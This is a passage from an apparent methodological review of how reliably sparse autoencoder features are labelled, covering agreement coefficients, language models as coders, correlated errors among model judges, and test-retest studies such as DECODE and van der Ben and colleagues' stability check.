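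The annotators agreed less on the type of relation, and their disagreements follow a pattern that kappa does not show. If two annotators use three categories in the same proportions, chance agreement is at least one third. Here a kappa of 0.576 and raw agreement of 70% imply chance agreement of only 0.29, so the annotators must have used the categories in different proportions. For 40 features, the published figures are possible only if one annotator chose the same relation in all 12 disagreements. That annotator used the relation 19 or 20 times and the other only 7 or 8. Krippendorff's alpha, which penalizes such a difference, would be just over 0.55.

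The figures don't show which relation it was, but the line between Equivalent and Shift is an obvious candidate. Liu and colleagues classify a feature that fires on construction materials and promotes "mortar" and "limestone" as Equivalent, and one that fires on legal citations and promotes "statutes" and "enacted" as Shift. A reasonable person could put both in the same category.

One of the study's main findings is that 70.7% of 215 features have different meanings at their two ends. A language model helped classify those features, and the authors reviewed the results. How much the annotators' disagreement matters for this finding depends on which categories they disagreed about. If they mainly disagreed about Equivalent and Shift, their estimates of the percentage would differ by nearly 30 points on the 40 features. If they mainly disagreed about Shift and Break, the percentage would barely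 change, since both count as different meanings. A three-by-three table of the annotators' answers would show which disagreements were most common.

Liu and colleagues do not report inter-rater agreement on how well the input and output interpretations fit. This is unfortunate because the input interpretations are the closest thing in the study to ordinary feature labels.

They also tested whether another model would score the interpretations in the same way. GPT-5.6-Sol rescored the results for the full set of 250 features using the same evidence and rules, without seeing the first model's scores or reasons:

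| Measure | Output score | Functional score |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 0.811 | 0.649 |
| Same pass-or-fail decision | 87.1% | 80.4% |

Liu and colleagues consider the pass-or-fail conclusions reasonably stable across the two models, but much of the 80.4% agreement on the functional score could be due to chance. DeepSeek-V4-Pro passed at least 80% of the functional interpretations. If GPT-5.6-Sol passed the same share, the two would agree at least 68% of the time by chance, and kappa would be 0.39 at most. Kappa could be higher if GPT-5.6-Sol passed a smaller share, so the study should have reported how many interpretations each model passed.

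The rank correlation of 0.649 between the models is lower than the correlations between the system and the annotators. However, the annotators rated a deliberately varied sample of 40 features, while GPT-5.6-Sol rated the full set, so the difference does not show that DeepSeek-V4-Pro judges more like a person than like another model. A fair comparison would use GPT-5.6-Sol's scores for the same 40 features.

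The annotators' backgrounds also limit the result. Both had interpreted SAE features before and both worked on the project, so two people without that background might have agreed less, even with the same written instructions. Hiding the system's scores prevented the annotators from copying them, but as authors they still had an interest in the method looking good, and DAFI had written every interpretation they rated. Including fluent but false interpretations as decoys would have tested whether the annotators rejected them.

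### Accepting a label and producing one

The annotators in Liu and colleagues' 2026 study agreed closely, while the crowdworkers who described neurons for MILAN often wrote quite different things. But the two groups had different tasks. The annotators decided whether to accept an interpretation they were given, while the crowdworkers had to write a description unaided. The comparison therefore can't show whether SAE features are clearer than neurons, or whether experts are more reliable than crowdworkers.

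Coders find it harder to write the same label than to accept the same label, even if they make no mistakes. Suppose a unit has three equally good labels, and each coder thinks of one at random. Two coders will write the same label only a third of the time, but both will accept any of the three if shown it. The first neuron quoted above may be an example, since someone who had written "chains, poles and animals" might readily accept "long, thin objects" after reading it. Coders who anchor on a published label will agree on it even more often.

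People can agree more when writing labels than when judging whether a proposed label is acceptable. Two people might both write "legs of animals" for a neuron and then disagree about whether "upper portion of animal legs" is an adequate label, because one is stricter about detail. Agreement on one task therefore can't be inferred from agreement on the other, and researchers should state which task their coefficient is for.

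In the 2026 study, the same two people judged the same 40 features. Kappa was 0.826 when they passed or failed an interpretation but 0.576 when they had to choose the type of relation themselves. This is some evidence that people agree less when they choose a description than when they check one. Choosing from three categories is still much easier than writing a label from scratch. However, the lower agreement may simply reflect badly defined categories, and the interval for that kappa is wide, at about 0.38 to 0.78.

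The yes, maybe or no ratings from 2024 record another kind of judgement, which is whether a unit has any clear interpretation. Two raters could both answer yes for a feature but have different interpretations in mind. Raters in the Gated and JumpReLU studies wrote down their explanations, so the researchers could have checked for this with little extra work if two people had rated each feature.

Measuring the gap between accepting published labels and producing new ones would require the same coders to do both tasks on the same units. They would have to write their own labels first, because they couldn't label a unit unaided after reading someone else's answer. The study would also need enough units to estimate both coefficients with useful precision, probably several hundred instead of 40, and at least some coders who had no part in the project.

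## Studies in which language models act as coders

Labeling several hundred units takes outsiders days of paid work, but language models can do it in minutes. In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) use three models as coders in a system for diagnosing faulty labels and features. They borrow openly from content analysis, treating consensus between the models as a proxy for reliability because features have no known correct labels.

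*Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026), a benchmark for content analysis, defines a coder by its exact model version, prompt and sampling settings, because agreement rates are hard to interpret or reproduce if any of these can vary. The coders in DECODE also differ in what they read. Llama 3.1 70B worked from examples that Kim and colleagues had selected, while the labels from GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite came from Neuronpedia, which had given those models different inputs. Disagreement between the three therefore partly reflects the choice of examples.

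### How DECODE measures consensus

DECODE covers all 16,384 features of one SAE, trained on layer 31 of Google's Gemma-2-9B. Each feature has three labels, one from each explainer. Two explainers rarely choose the same words, so the system splits every label into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings into clusters, using numerical representations of the text. An explainer that writes *p* phrases gives each a weight of 1/*p*, so a wordy explainer counts no more than a terse one. The score for cluster *k* is

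$$S_k = \frac{E_k - 1}{N - 1}\sum_{j \in k} w_j$$

where N is the number of explainers, E_k is how many of them have a phrase in the cluster, and w_j is the weight of phrase *j*. A cluster with phrases from only one explainer scores 0. The consensus score for the feature is the sum of the cluster scores divided by N.

Suppose the explainers write these labels for one feature:

| Explainer | Phrases | Weight of each phrase |
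|---|---|---|
| A | "plural nouns", "in recipes" | 1/2 |
| B | "nouns in the plural" | 1 |
| C | "plural words", "cooking instructions", "numbered lists" | 1/3 |

All three mention plurals, so that cluster scores 1 × (1/2 + 1 + 1/3) = 1.83. Two mention cooking, which scores 1/2 × (1/2 + 1/3) = 0.42. Only C mentions numbered lists, which score 0. The total is 2.25, and dividing by three gives a consensus of 0.75.

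Unlike kappa or alpha, this score does not correct for chance. If all three explainers wrote "words in sentences" for every feature, every feature would get a perfect 1. The score also depends on the clustering program, which does the job of the matcher in the matching task, and a looser standard of similarity would raise the scores. Subtracting the consensus between labels of different features would correct for both problems.

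Kim and colleagues acknowledge that explainers may agree because they share a bias. As a second check, they score each label by fuzzing, detection, and similarity in meaning to the activating texts. Llama does the fuzzing and detection for all three models' labels, including its own.

### What three experts made of the features

Kim and colleagues then asked three interpretability researchers to use the system to sort the features into five categories: those that are well explained, those whose labels miss a pattern in the wording, those whose labels miss a pattern in the context, those that fire on examples with no coherent pattern ("noisy activation"), and those that split one concept arbitrarily with a neighbouring feature. Each researcher made 138 to 168 judgements by hand in about two hours. A classifier trained on these judgements sorted the rest.

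| Final category | Expert 1 | Expert 2 | Expert 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well explained | 8,403 | 7,567 | 7,319 |
| Noisy activation | 7,123 | 7,369 | 7,613 |
| Missed wording pattern | 70 | 1,187 | 820 |
| Missed context | 731 | 243 | 590 |
| Arbitrary split | 57 | 18 | 42 |

The experts' totals for the two largest categories are similar, but the experts may not have put the same features in them. The totals for missed wording patterns differ by a factor of 17. Each expert had found only three to six such features by hand, so the classifier had very few examples to learn from.

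Pairwise kappa between the experts ranged from 0.481 to 0.663. The experts differed mainly in strictness, with one calling a feature well explained where another saw noise. Only 33 features received hand labels from more than one expert. If the kappas come from those features, each is based on 16 to 25 of them and has a 95% interval of roughly ±0.3. The system had also steered the experts towards ambiguous features, so they might have agreed more on a random sample.

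To judge accuracy, Kim and colleagues built a reference set from the 233 features that at least one expert had fully labelled by hand. Claude Opus 4.8 and one author labelled these features separately. The author, who did not see the experts' labels, then consulted the model's reasons and chose each feature's final category. Kim and colleagues say these final labels reflect the author's interpretation of the categories and are not independent ground truth. The model's reasons may also have swayed the author.

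The reported score is macro-F1, which runs from 0 to 1. The F1 for a category is high only if the coder finds most of the features that belong there and adds few that don't. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the five categories, so rare categories count as much as common ones.

| Source of the labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Automatic scores alone | 0.36 |
| One expert, with the classifier filling the gaps | 0.37–0.41 |
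| Two experts, with the classifier filling the gaps | 0.50–0.54 |
| All three experts | 0.62 |
| One expert's hand labels only | 0.60–0.65 |
| One expert's classifier-filled labels only | 0.23–0.29 |

Most of the rise from about 0.40 to 0.62 came from replacing the classifier's predictions with human labels. At least one expert had labelled each feature in the reference set by hand, so combining the experts' labels meant that no predictions were needed. This replacement changed 259 labels, for a net gain of 158 correct ones, while majority voting changed 21, for a net gain of nine. The group did about as well as each expert had done on the features they labelled by hand.

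The experts did catch noisy features that the automatic scores had missed. Sorting by scores alone identified only 10% of the noisy features and classified 58% of them as well explained, while the experts identified between 67% and 87%. The experts also found a problem that measuring agreement about a single feature could not reveal. One feature fired on words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not on "state", which had its own feature. Each feature's label seemed faithful until an expert compared the two features.

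The consensus display also misled one expert, who read the clusters before the examples. For one feature, the label in the clusters was "missing". The expert found few cases of that idea in the examples and marked the labels as inadequate, then noticed that the examples expressed it in other words, such as "citation omitted", and reversed the decision. The same thing happened with two more features. The other two experts, who formed a hypothesis from the examples first, made no such reversals. Kim and colleagues recommend that such systems show the evidence before the consensus to avoid this kind of influence, which is also the usual reason for blinding coders.

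### A model checks a formula

A language model can also act as a second coder for a method that does not itself use one. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, classify features from their weights, without using examples that activate them. They compare a feature's direction with the network's representation of every token in its vocabulary and list the closest tokens. For one feature, the list includes "freezer", "refrigeration", "ice" and "chilled". Their formula counts a feature as semantic if it passes three thresholds: the top tokens are spelled alike, the network represents them alike, and the feature's effect is concentrated on a few of them.

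Liu and Deng checked the formula against Llama-3-70B-Instruct. The model received only a feature's top five tokens, not the formula's result, and answered yes or no to whether they expressed one coherent meaning. It classified 2,000 features in each of eight layers, for three networks and two ways of comparing features with tokens, or 96,000 features in all. Mean kappa was 0.83, ranging from 0.80 to 0.87 across the six combinations of network and comparison method.

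The choice of features made this agreement easier to reach. The sample from each layer contained 1,000 features that had passed all three thresholds and 1,000 that had failed all three, but none that had passed one or two. The formula classifies those omitted features as not semantic, but a reader could easily disagree. Suppose, to take invented proportions, that a quarter of features pass all three thresholds, a quarter fail all three, and the model classifies half of the rest as semantic. If the model's accuracy on the clear cases stayed the same, kappa over all features would be about 0.4.

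The equal split also fixes chance agreement at 50%, whereas only about a quarter of the Gemma features pass. A kappa of 0.83 is therefore good evidence that the formula and the model agree on clear cases, but it doesn't show whether two coders would give those features the same label. Liu and Deng also provide evidence about what the features do, which agreement alone can't. They removed semantic features from the network one at a time, and in 88% to 100% of comparisons this changed the predicted token's score more than removing a non-semantic feature of similar size.

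Agreement was much lower in a study that included the doubtful cases. In *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs* (2026), three psychologists and the model Qwen3-235B-Thinking separately judged whether each of 723 candidate SAE features was valid. The psychologists discussed their disagreements and settled on 138 features. The model kept 286, including 103 of those 138. Raw agreement was therefore 70%. The paper does not report kappa for this comparison, but these counts give a value of 0.31.

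The paper describes the model as an effective auxiliary tool, and its final workflow has a psychologist audit the model's labels. A psychologist who reviewed only the features the model kept would have 60% less to read but would miss 35 of the 138 valid features.

### High agreement with a lower correlation

In *C2R*, Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026) propose a way to train SAEs that discourages several features from sharing one concept. To check that the features stay interpretable, they have one model write a label from 15 activating texts and another, GPT-5-mini, predict which of 15 new texts activate the feature. The feature's score is the share of correct predictions.

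Three people repeated the whole process for 30 features, each writing their own labels and then making 450 predictions. On average, their predictions matched GPT-5-mini's 97.3% of the time, but the correlation between their scores and the model's was only 0.74, ranging from 0.63 to 0.86 across individuals.

Both figures can hold because the 97.3% measures agreement on predictions about single texts, while the correlation compares the scores of whole features. An annotator who matched the model on 97.3% of 450 predictions differed on about 12. Whenever the two differed, one was right and the other wrong, so each difference moved their scores for that feature apart by one correct prediction, or 0.067 on a scale from 0 to 1.

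How much this lowers the correlation depends on how widely the scores vary. Suppose the 12 differences fall on 12 different features and favour the person and the model equally often. The correlation would then be about 0.98 if the standard deviation of the scores were 0.20, but about 0.75 if it were 0.06. The average score for SAEs of this kind was about 0.92, so many features probably scored close to the maximum, and one or two predictions could change their order.

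The match rate is high even after correcting for chance. If a third of the texts activated each feature, for instance, kappa would be about 0.94. Testing predictions also avoids the problem of comparing wordings, because two labels that lead to the same predictions count as equivalent. But the test was probably too easy to reveal differences between similar labels. In Jin and colleagues' published example, the feature fires on words for round shapes, and the other texts concern subjects such as Facebook and financial trading, so a label as loose as "shapes" would have worked nearly as well.

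The correlation matters more to someone who wants to rank features or discard the worst than it did to Jin and colleagues, who mainly needed averages for whole SAEs. Those averages are less sensitive to stray predictions. When they repeated the scoring with GPT-5, the five training methods ranked in the same order, and the two models' scores correlated at 0.81 to 0.94 for each method. But GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini come from the same developer and may make many of the same mistakes.

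### The effective number of coders

If coders make the same mistakes, adding more of them raises the count of votes faster than the amount of evidence. The effective number of coders measures this loss. Suppose each of *k* coders has an error rate with variance *v* from item to item, and let *r* be the average correlation between the errors of two coders. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, show that the variance of the panel's average error is

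$$\frac{v}{k}\,[1 + (k-1)r]$$

With independent coders, *r* is 0 and the variance is *v*/*k*. The effective number is the size of the independent panel that would have the same variance as the real one:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)r}$$

As *k* grows, this approaches 1/*r*. If the error correlation is 0.5, even a thousand coders are worth only two.

Shared errors also raise the agreement coefficients. The table extends the earlier example, in which two coders each judge 80% of labels correctly, half the labels are adequate, and the coders reject adequate labels as often as they accept inadequate ones.

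| Error correlation | Kappa between two coders | Effective number, 3 coders | Effective number, 9 coders | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | 3.0 | 9.0 | none |
| 0.10 | 0.42 | 2.5 | 5.0 | 10 |
| 0.39 | 0.61 | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| 0.56 | 0.72 | 1.4 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

The coders are equally accurate in every row. In the last row, shared mistakes alone raise kappa above 0.667, the minimum that content analysts require for tentative conclusions, and a panel of nine coders is equivalent to fewer than two independent ones. A high coefficient between models may therefore reflect accurate coding or shared mistakes, unless something is known about their errors.

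### Measured correlations between models

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation for nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models acted as judges, the term in this literature for models that evaluate text, and decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items also had answers from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong when it disagreed with the human majority.

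The mean error correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones (95% interval 2.07 to 2.31). The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, barely more than the best single judge's 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have reached about 94%. Even when all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% expected if their errors were independent.

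The effective number was 2.35 and 2.48 on two other language-inference datasets, and 1.99 on a task of choosing the better of two responses. Changing the prompt, the order of the answers or the randomness of the output made almost no difference. Asking the judges to reason step by step made their errors more alike and reduced the effective number to 1.94.

Human panels did better, with an effective number between 4.0 and 5.8. Kohli drew ten answers per item from the pool of 100, treating the annotators as interchangeable, so the ten people could differ between items. With ten answers, the published numbers imply an error correlation between about 0.08 and 0.16. The comparison favours people in one respect, because the human majority defines the correct answer. A mistake that most people make therefore counts as correct, and a judge that avoids it is marked wrong.

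Hossain and colleagues (September 2026) tested newer models on choosing the better of two responses. GPT-5.6-Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, which come from different providers, each chose correctly on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. Their mean error correlation was 0.56 (95% interval 0.42 to 0.68), which makes the three equivalent to 1.41 independent judges. They were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. At an error rate of 8%, a correlation of 0.56 means that when one model is wrong, a given other model is also wrong about 60% of the time.

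Smaller open models were less accurate, but their errors were more independent. Five of them, each used with two prompts, formed a panel of ten with an error correlation of about 0.2 and an effective number of 3.5. The correlation between the strongest models hardly changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for item difficulty, as measured by the open models' results. This suggests that the correlation isn't mainly due to strong models all failing on the hard items, though Hossain and colleagues don't claim to know the cause.

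The loss of independence also affects significance tests. In one subject area, Hossain and colleagues drew many panels of 100 pairs and compared two tests of whether the judges favoured the reference answers. In 28% of the panels, a test that treated every vote as a separate observation found a significant difference, while a test that treated each pair as one observation did not. The same mistake is easy to make with features. If three models each code the same 300 features, there are 300 observations, and a confidence interval that counts all 900 codes as observations would be too narrow.

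A panel's effective number also depends on what the panel is for. Li and Yu (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, found that 32 judges were worth 2.0 to 2.2 votes when each answer was either right or wrong. When the aim was to reproduce the whole spread of human answers, the same panel was worth between 2.3 and 6.5 people, depending on the task and the measure. An effective number for accepting or rejecting labels may therefore not apply to a study of the range of labels people would write.

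### From judging text to labelling features

None of these panels labelled features, so any conclusion about feature labels is an inference from other tasks. Kohli notes that the correlation may differ when models produce open-ended text. Explainers could be more independent than judges because the judges had only three possible answers and explainers have many more. They could also be less independent, since they usually read the same few activating examples and a coincidence in those examples could mislead all of them.

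Measuring the correlation between coders' errors directly requires knowing which answers are wrong, and feature labels have no known correct answers to compare against. Predictions about when a feature fires can be checked against the network's activations, so Jin and colleagues' figures allow a rough estimate. If the 30 features were typical, the person and GPT-5-mini each got about 8% of the 450 predictions wrong, or 36. Since they differed on only 12 predictions, they must have shared about 30 of those errors, which gives an error correlation of about 0.8 between the person and the model.

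This estimate depends on an assumed error rate and comes from a small study. Some of the shared errors probably come from the features themselves, because any coder will fail on a text that activates a feature for no visible reason. Others may come from the 15 examples that both coders read before writing their labels. In either case, replacing one of the two models with a person would not have made the errors independent. Giving each coder a different set of activating examples might remove some of the shared errors, but the agreement coefficient would then also reflect differences between the samples.

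### Choosing a more varied panel

A common precaution is to use models from different developers. The evidence for it is mixed:

| Study | Error correlation within a family or provider | Error correlation between them |
|---|---|---|
| *SynthAVE* | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Kohli | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Hossain and colleagues, strongest models | 0.40 | 0.42 |

*SynthAVE* (2026) comes closest to ordinary labelling, because it used 21 combinations of model and prompt to check labels for products in online shops. Together they were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, and a model from a new family added more than a new prompt did. The panel outperformed every individual judge, unlike most of Kohli's panels. In Kohli's study, the three most similar pairs of judges all combined models from different families, and the most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60). Keeping only the best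 judge from each family reduced the effective number of votes from 2.18 to 1.93.

In Hossain and colleagues' study, adding five weaker, open models to six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.88 to 3.83. The error correlation between a leading model and a small open one was only 0.07. But the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for a panel of only GPT, Claude and Grok. The effective number measures how much the votes repeat each other, so adding coders that make frequent but different mistakes can raise it.

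Li and Yu looked for panels with both a larger effective size and higher accuracy. They started with the five or seven most accurate judges and swapped at most two of them, which raised one measure of effective size by 25% to 56% and accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. Researchers need human answers to choose the swaps, so the missing answer key is a problem here too.

Kohli tried two more sophisticated ways to combine the judges' votes. One estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, and the other weights judges by their known accuracy. Neither closed more than 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and the accuracy independent judges would achieve.

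### A small trusted set

Hossain and colleagues recommend collecting about 100 items with trusted answers and using them to estimate the judges' accuracy and shared errors before choosing a voting rule. The gains from this procedure were small. In their strictest test, it improved precision by 0.12 percentage points, with a confidence interval that included zero. On each of eight fact-checking datasets, it led to an ordinary majority vote.

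The trusted answers are more useful for finding errors that the votes conceal. Hossain and colleagues built a test with items on which half the judges, those most influenced by the order of the two responses, tended to support the wrong one. As the share of these items rose from 5% to 20%, the precision of the decisions with the largest majorities fell from 0.90 to 0.79. Meanwhile, the correlation between votes dropped and the effective number it implied rose from 3.4 to 6.0, so someone who watched only that number would have thought the panel was improving.

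Researchers can assemble a trusted set for features without knowing what any feature means. The correct answer for a random control is "no pattern", and coders should reject decoy labels. If two explainers repeatedly report patterns in the same random controls, they share at least one kind of error. Researchers can use texts with recorded activations to test whether coders who apply a label fail on the same items. A few dozen controls would give only a rough estimate of the correlation, since Kohli's estimates became stable at around 200 items. Controls also can't show whether the models share an error that affects only real features, such as describing a topic when the pattern is grammatical.

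### Bringing in human coders

Human coders are the obvious choice for raters whose errors differ from a model's, but they can also agree on a wrong answer. In *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026), an expert compared human and model codes for qualitative data without knowing which was which. For some codes, the human coders agreed on an interpretation, but the expert rejected it in favour of the model's. The paper attributes this to a conservative bias that the human coders shared. For other codes, people and models agreed moderately well, but the expert endorsed neither. Marks and colleagues' raters, who tended to describe features by topic and overlook grammar, may have shared a similar kind of bias.

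Cost limits how much coding people can do. The experts in DECODE earned $70 an hour and needed about a minute for each judgement, so one expert would need roughly 270 hours to judge all 16,384 features once. Kim and colleagues suggest sending only doubtful features to additional experts and recording each decision in a shared codebook.

That would catch the features on which the models disagree, but not those on which they are all wrong in the same way. Kohli's judges were unanimous on about a third of the items and were still wrong on one in eleven of those. As a partial solution, one of the DECODE experts proposed that the system also show a random sample of the features it had sorted with confidence. For example, people might label 200 features on which all the explainers agree, without seeing the explainers' labels. If a matcher found that 30 of the human labels described a different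 concept, the researchers could estimate that the models' consensus differs from human judgement on 15% of such features, with a 95% interval of about 10% to 20%.

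## Studies that rerun the labelling process

A panel of coders shows how much a label depends on who wrote it. To measure the effect of another choice, such as which texts the explainer reads, researchers can label the same unit again with only that choice changed. This is a form of test-retest reliability, a psychology term for how consistent people's results are when they take a test twice. For feature labels, researchers usually compare the labels' automatic scores across runs. Because these scores are continuous, the usual coefficient is the intraclass correlation instead of kappa.

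### The intraclass correlation

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of variance in the scores that comes from stable differences between the units:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between}} + \sigma^2_{\text{within}}}$$

It is 1 if every unit gets the same score each time, and about 0 if a unit's score in one run is no guide to its score in the next. Suppose four features get these scores in two runs:

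| Feature | Run 1 | Run 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| C | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| D | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.45 |

For *k* runs, let MS_b be *k* times the variance of the features' averages, which is 0.0667 here. Let MS_w be the average variance of a feature's own scores, which is 0.005. The simplest estimate, called the one-way ICC, is

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{MS_b - MS_w}{MS_b + (k-1)\,MS_w} = \frac{0.0667 - 0.005}{0.0667 + 0.005} \approx 0.86$$

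Interval alpha for the same scores is 0.84.

Each feature's score changed by 0.10 between the runs. If the changes stayed the same, the ICC would be 0.54 with the four averages half as far apart and −0.09 with them a quarter as far apart, even though the scoring would be just as repeatable. A negative estimate means that the averages differ less than expected from random variation. *Variability of multidimensional diffusion–relaxation MRI estimates in the human brain* treats negative values as zero and notes that researchers can raise the ICC by choosing participants who differ more in age. Similarly, a sample of very good and very bad labels will produce a higher ICC than a sample of ordinary ones.

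The one-way ICC also falls when scores in one run are lower overall than in another. If every score in run 2 were 0.20 lower, the gaps between features within each run would not change, but the one-way ICC would drop from 0.86 to 0.45. The consistency ICC is unaffected by such shifts and would be 0.82 either way. Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating both, along with the absolute-agreement ICC. If the consistency ICC is larger than the absolute-agreement ICC, there is a systematic shift between runs, and they consider the one-way ICC invalid and misleading.

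### Changing one choice at a time

In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) reran the labelling process for SAE features from two language models. One was Pythia-160M, a small research model, and the other was Apertus-8B, a multilingual Swiss model about 50 times as large. They changed four things, one at a time:

| Choice | Versions |
|---|---|
| Corpus | the Pile (mixed web text), C4 (cleaned web text), Wikipedia, GitHub code |
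| Draw of examples | five random sets of 10 texts from the feature's 100 strongest |
| Explainer | Gemini Flash, GPT-4o mini |
| Wording | the original label and three paraphrases |

Gemini Flash scored all the labels by simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity. Purity measures whether the texts that activate a feature most strongly express the labelled concept. The scorer rates each text 0 (concept absent), 1 (partly present) or 2 (clearly present), and the researchers discard the 1s. They rank the remaining texts by how strongly they activate the feature. For each text that expresses the concept, they calculate what share of the texts from the top of the ranking down to that text express it. Purity is the average of these shares. If the first and third of three texts express the concept, purity is (1 + 2/3)/2 = 0.83.

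The ICCs were as follows:

| Choice changed | Model | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus | Pythia | 0.028 | 0.151 | 0.076 | 0.122 |
| | Apertus | 0.155 | 0.414 | 0.018 | 0.110 |
| Draw of examples | Pythia | −0.021 | 0.178 | 0.349 | −0.010 |
| | Apertus | −0.049 | 0.071 | 0.162 | −0.078 |
| Explainer | Pythia | 0.568 | 0.747 | 0.295 | 0.480 |
| | Apertus | 0.435 | 0.846 | 0.129 | 0.289 |
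| Wording | Pythia | 0.860 | 0.824 | 0.240 | 0.650 |
| | Apertus | 0.930 | 0.926 | 0.267 | 0.849 |

Van der Ben and colleagues call an ICC of at least 0.75 good and one below 0.50 poor. For every score except fuzzing, changing the explainer reduced reliability less than drawing new examples did. An audit that only compared explainers on the same texts would therefore miss the larger source of variation for those scores.

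A low ICC across corpora is harder to interpret, because a feature may be specialised for one kind of text or a new corpus may reveal a second meaning. But van der Ben and colleagues found poor reliability even between the Pile and C4, which are both general web text.

Some of the reliability figures may be low because the features hardly differed in score. Each detection score comes from 10 activating texts and 10 others, so one changed answer moves it by 0.05. When the researchers redrew the examples on Pythia, the standard deviation between features was only 0.05 to 0.06, so a single text could change a feature's rank. Fuzzing scores on Pythia averaged between 0.53 and 0.57, and guessing would give 0.50. In Paulo and colleagues' study, fuzzing came closest to human ratings, so the scorer may have been unable to do the task in this set-up.

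Unstable scores matter most for picking out the best features. For simulation and detection, the ten highest-scoring features in one draw shared, on average, fewer than one feature with the top ten in another. For detection on Pythia, about nine of the top ten stayed the same after a paraphrase, but only about one did after a change of explainer, despite the ICC of 0.747. Many detection scores are tied, so which features make the top ten is partly arbitrary.

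Van der Ben and colleagues also compared three SAE designs, because papers often use these scores to argue that one design is more interpretable than another. For every score on both models, the corpus, the draw of examples, the explainer and the wording together accounted for more variance than the design did. Comparing four sources with one favours this result, but the draw alone also accounted for more variance than the design. Changing the design moved the average simulation score by at most 0.17, while redrawing the examples moved it by up to 0.65.

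### Similar labels with different scores

Pythia feature 2208 received almost the same label in all five draws. The first was "Algebraic equations, variable assignments, and mathematical expressions", and the others were near-paraphrases. Its detection score was 0.650 every time, but its simulation score ranged from −0.177 to 0.729 and its purity from 0.303 to 0.793. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that similar wording does not indicate stable scores, and they attribute the variation to the texts used for scoring.

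Much of the variation was not specific to this feature, however:

| | Draw 1 | Draw 2 | Draw 3 | Draw 4 | Draw 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, feature 2208 | 0.251 | 0.729 | 0.498 | −0.008 | −0.177 |
| Simulation, Pythia average | 0.206 | 0.273 | 0.522 | 0.081 | −0.124 |
| Simulation, Apertus average | 0.151 | 0.205 | 0.459 | 0.085 | −0.128 |
| Purity, Pythia average | 0.554 | 0.623 | 0.485 | 0.394 | 0.302 |
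| Purity, Apertus average | 0.559 | 0.610 | 0.460 | 0.398 | 0.283 |

In four of the five draws, feature 2208 scored within 0.1 of the average simulation score for all the Pythia features. The averages rose and fell in almost the same pattern on both models. If each feature had been sampled separately at random, sampling error should have nearly cancelled out over about 240 features, and the averages would have differed by only a few hundredths between draws. Something common to all the features must therefore have changed. Each draw may have used the same random seed for every feature and so taken examples from the same positions in each feature's list.

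This affects the ICCs for redrawn examples, because van der Ben and colleagues used the one-way version that Liljequist and colleagues warn about. If every feature had a score in every draw, the published averages and standard deviations imply a consistency ICC for simulation of about 0.12 on Pythia and 0.04 on Apertus. These values are still poor, so the main conclusion stands. But contrary to the paper's interpretation, the negative figures do not mean that the order of the features was less consistent than chance.

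The evidence that the labels themselves stayed the same is also weaker than it looks, because labels with different meanings can still score high on the similarity measure. On Pythia, the average similarity between numerical representations of the labels' meanings was 0.89 when the examples changed and 0.85 when the explainer changed. But one Apertus feature received labels about headings, the ends of phrases, passive constructions and assembly code, and their average similarity was still 0.81. The matching task described earlier would avoid this problem because it also compares labels from different features.

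### The stability check and the reporting checklist

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a Stability Check to run before interpreting differences in scores. Researchers repeat the evaluation several times while changing one factor, by default the random draw. They then calculate the ICC and the Jaccard lift, which is the overlap between the lists of top features divided by the overlap expected from random lists. The ICC should be at least 0.5 and the Jaccard lift at least 2. In the paper's own data, none of the four scores reaches an ICC of 0.5 when the examples are redrawn.

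A fixed ICC threshold has the weakness shown in the worked example, because a sample of similar features can fail it even if each score barely changes between runs. Reporting the mean and standard deviation for each run would let readers detect this, as well as shifts like those in the table.

Their Minimum Reporting Checklist has five entries:

- the name, size and subject matter of the corpus
- the number of activating examples and how the researchers selected them
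- the number of independent draws
- the name and version of the explainer
- at least one measure of stability

An auditor would also need the name of the scorer and its prompt. Van der Ben and colleagues used only one scorer, so their figures don't include differences between scorers. They tested two small commercial models as explainers, one layer in each language model, and 100 to 267 features per condition. They had no condition in which nothing changed, so they didn't measure how much the scorer's answers vary on identical material. Gemini Flash both wrote and scored the paraphrases, which may have made the scores look more stable. When GPT-4o mini wrote them instead, the ICC for purity on Pythia fell from 0.65 to 0.46, though detection remained good at 0.87.

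### Training the autoencoder again

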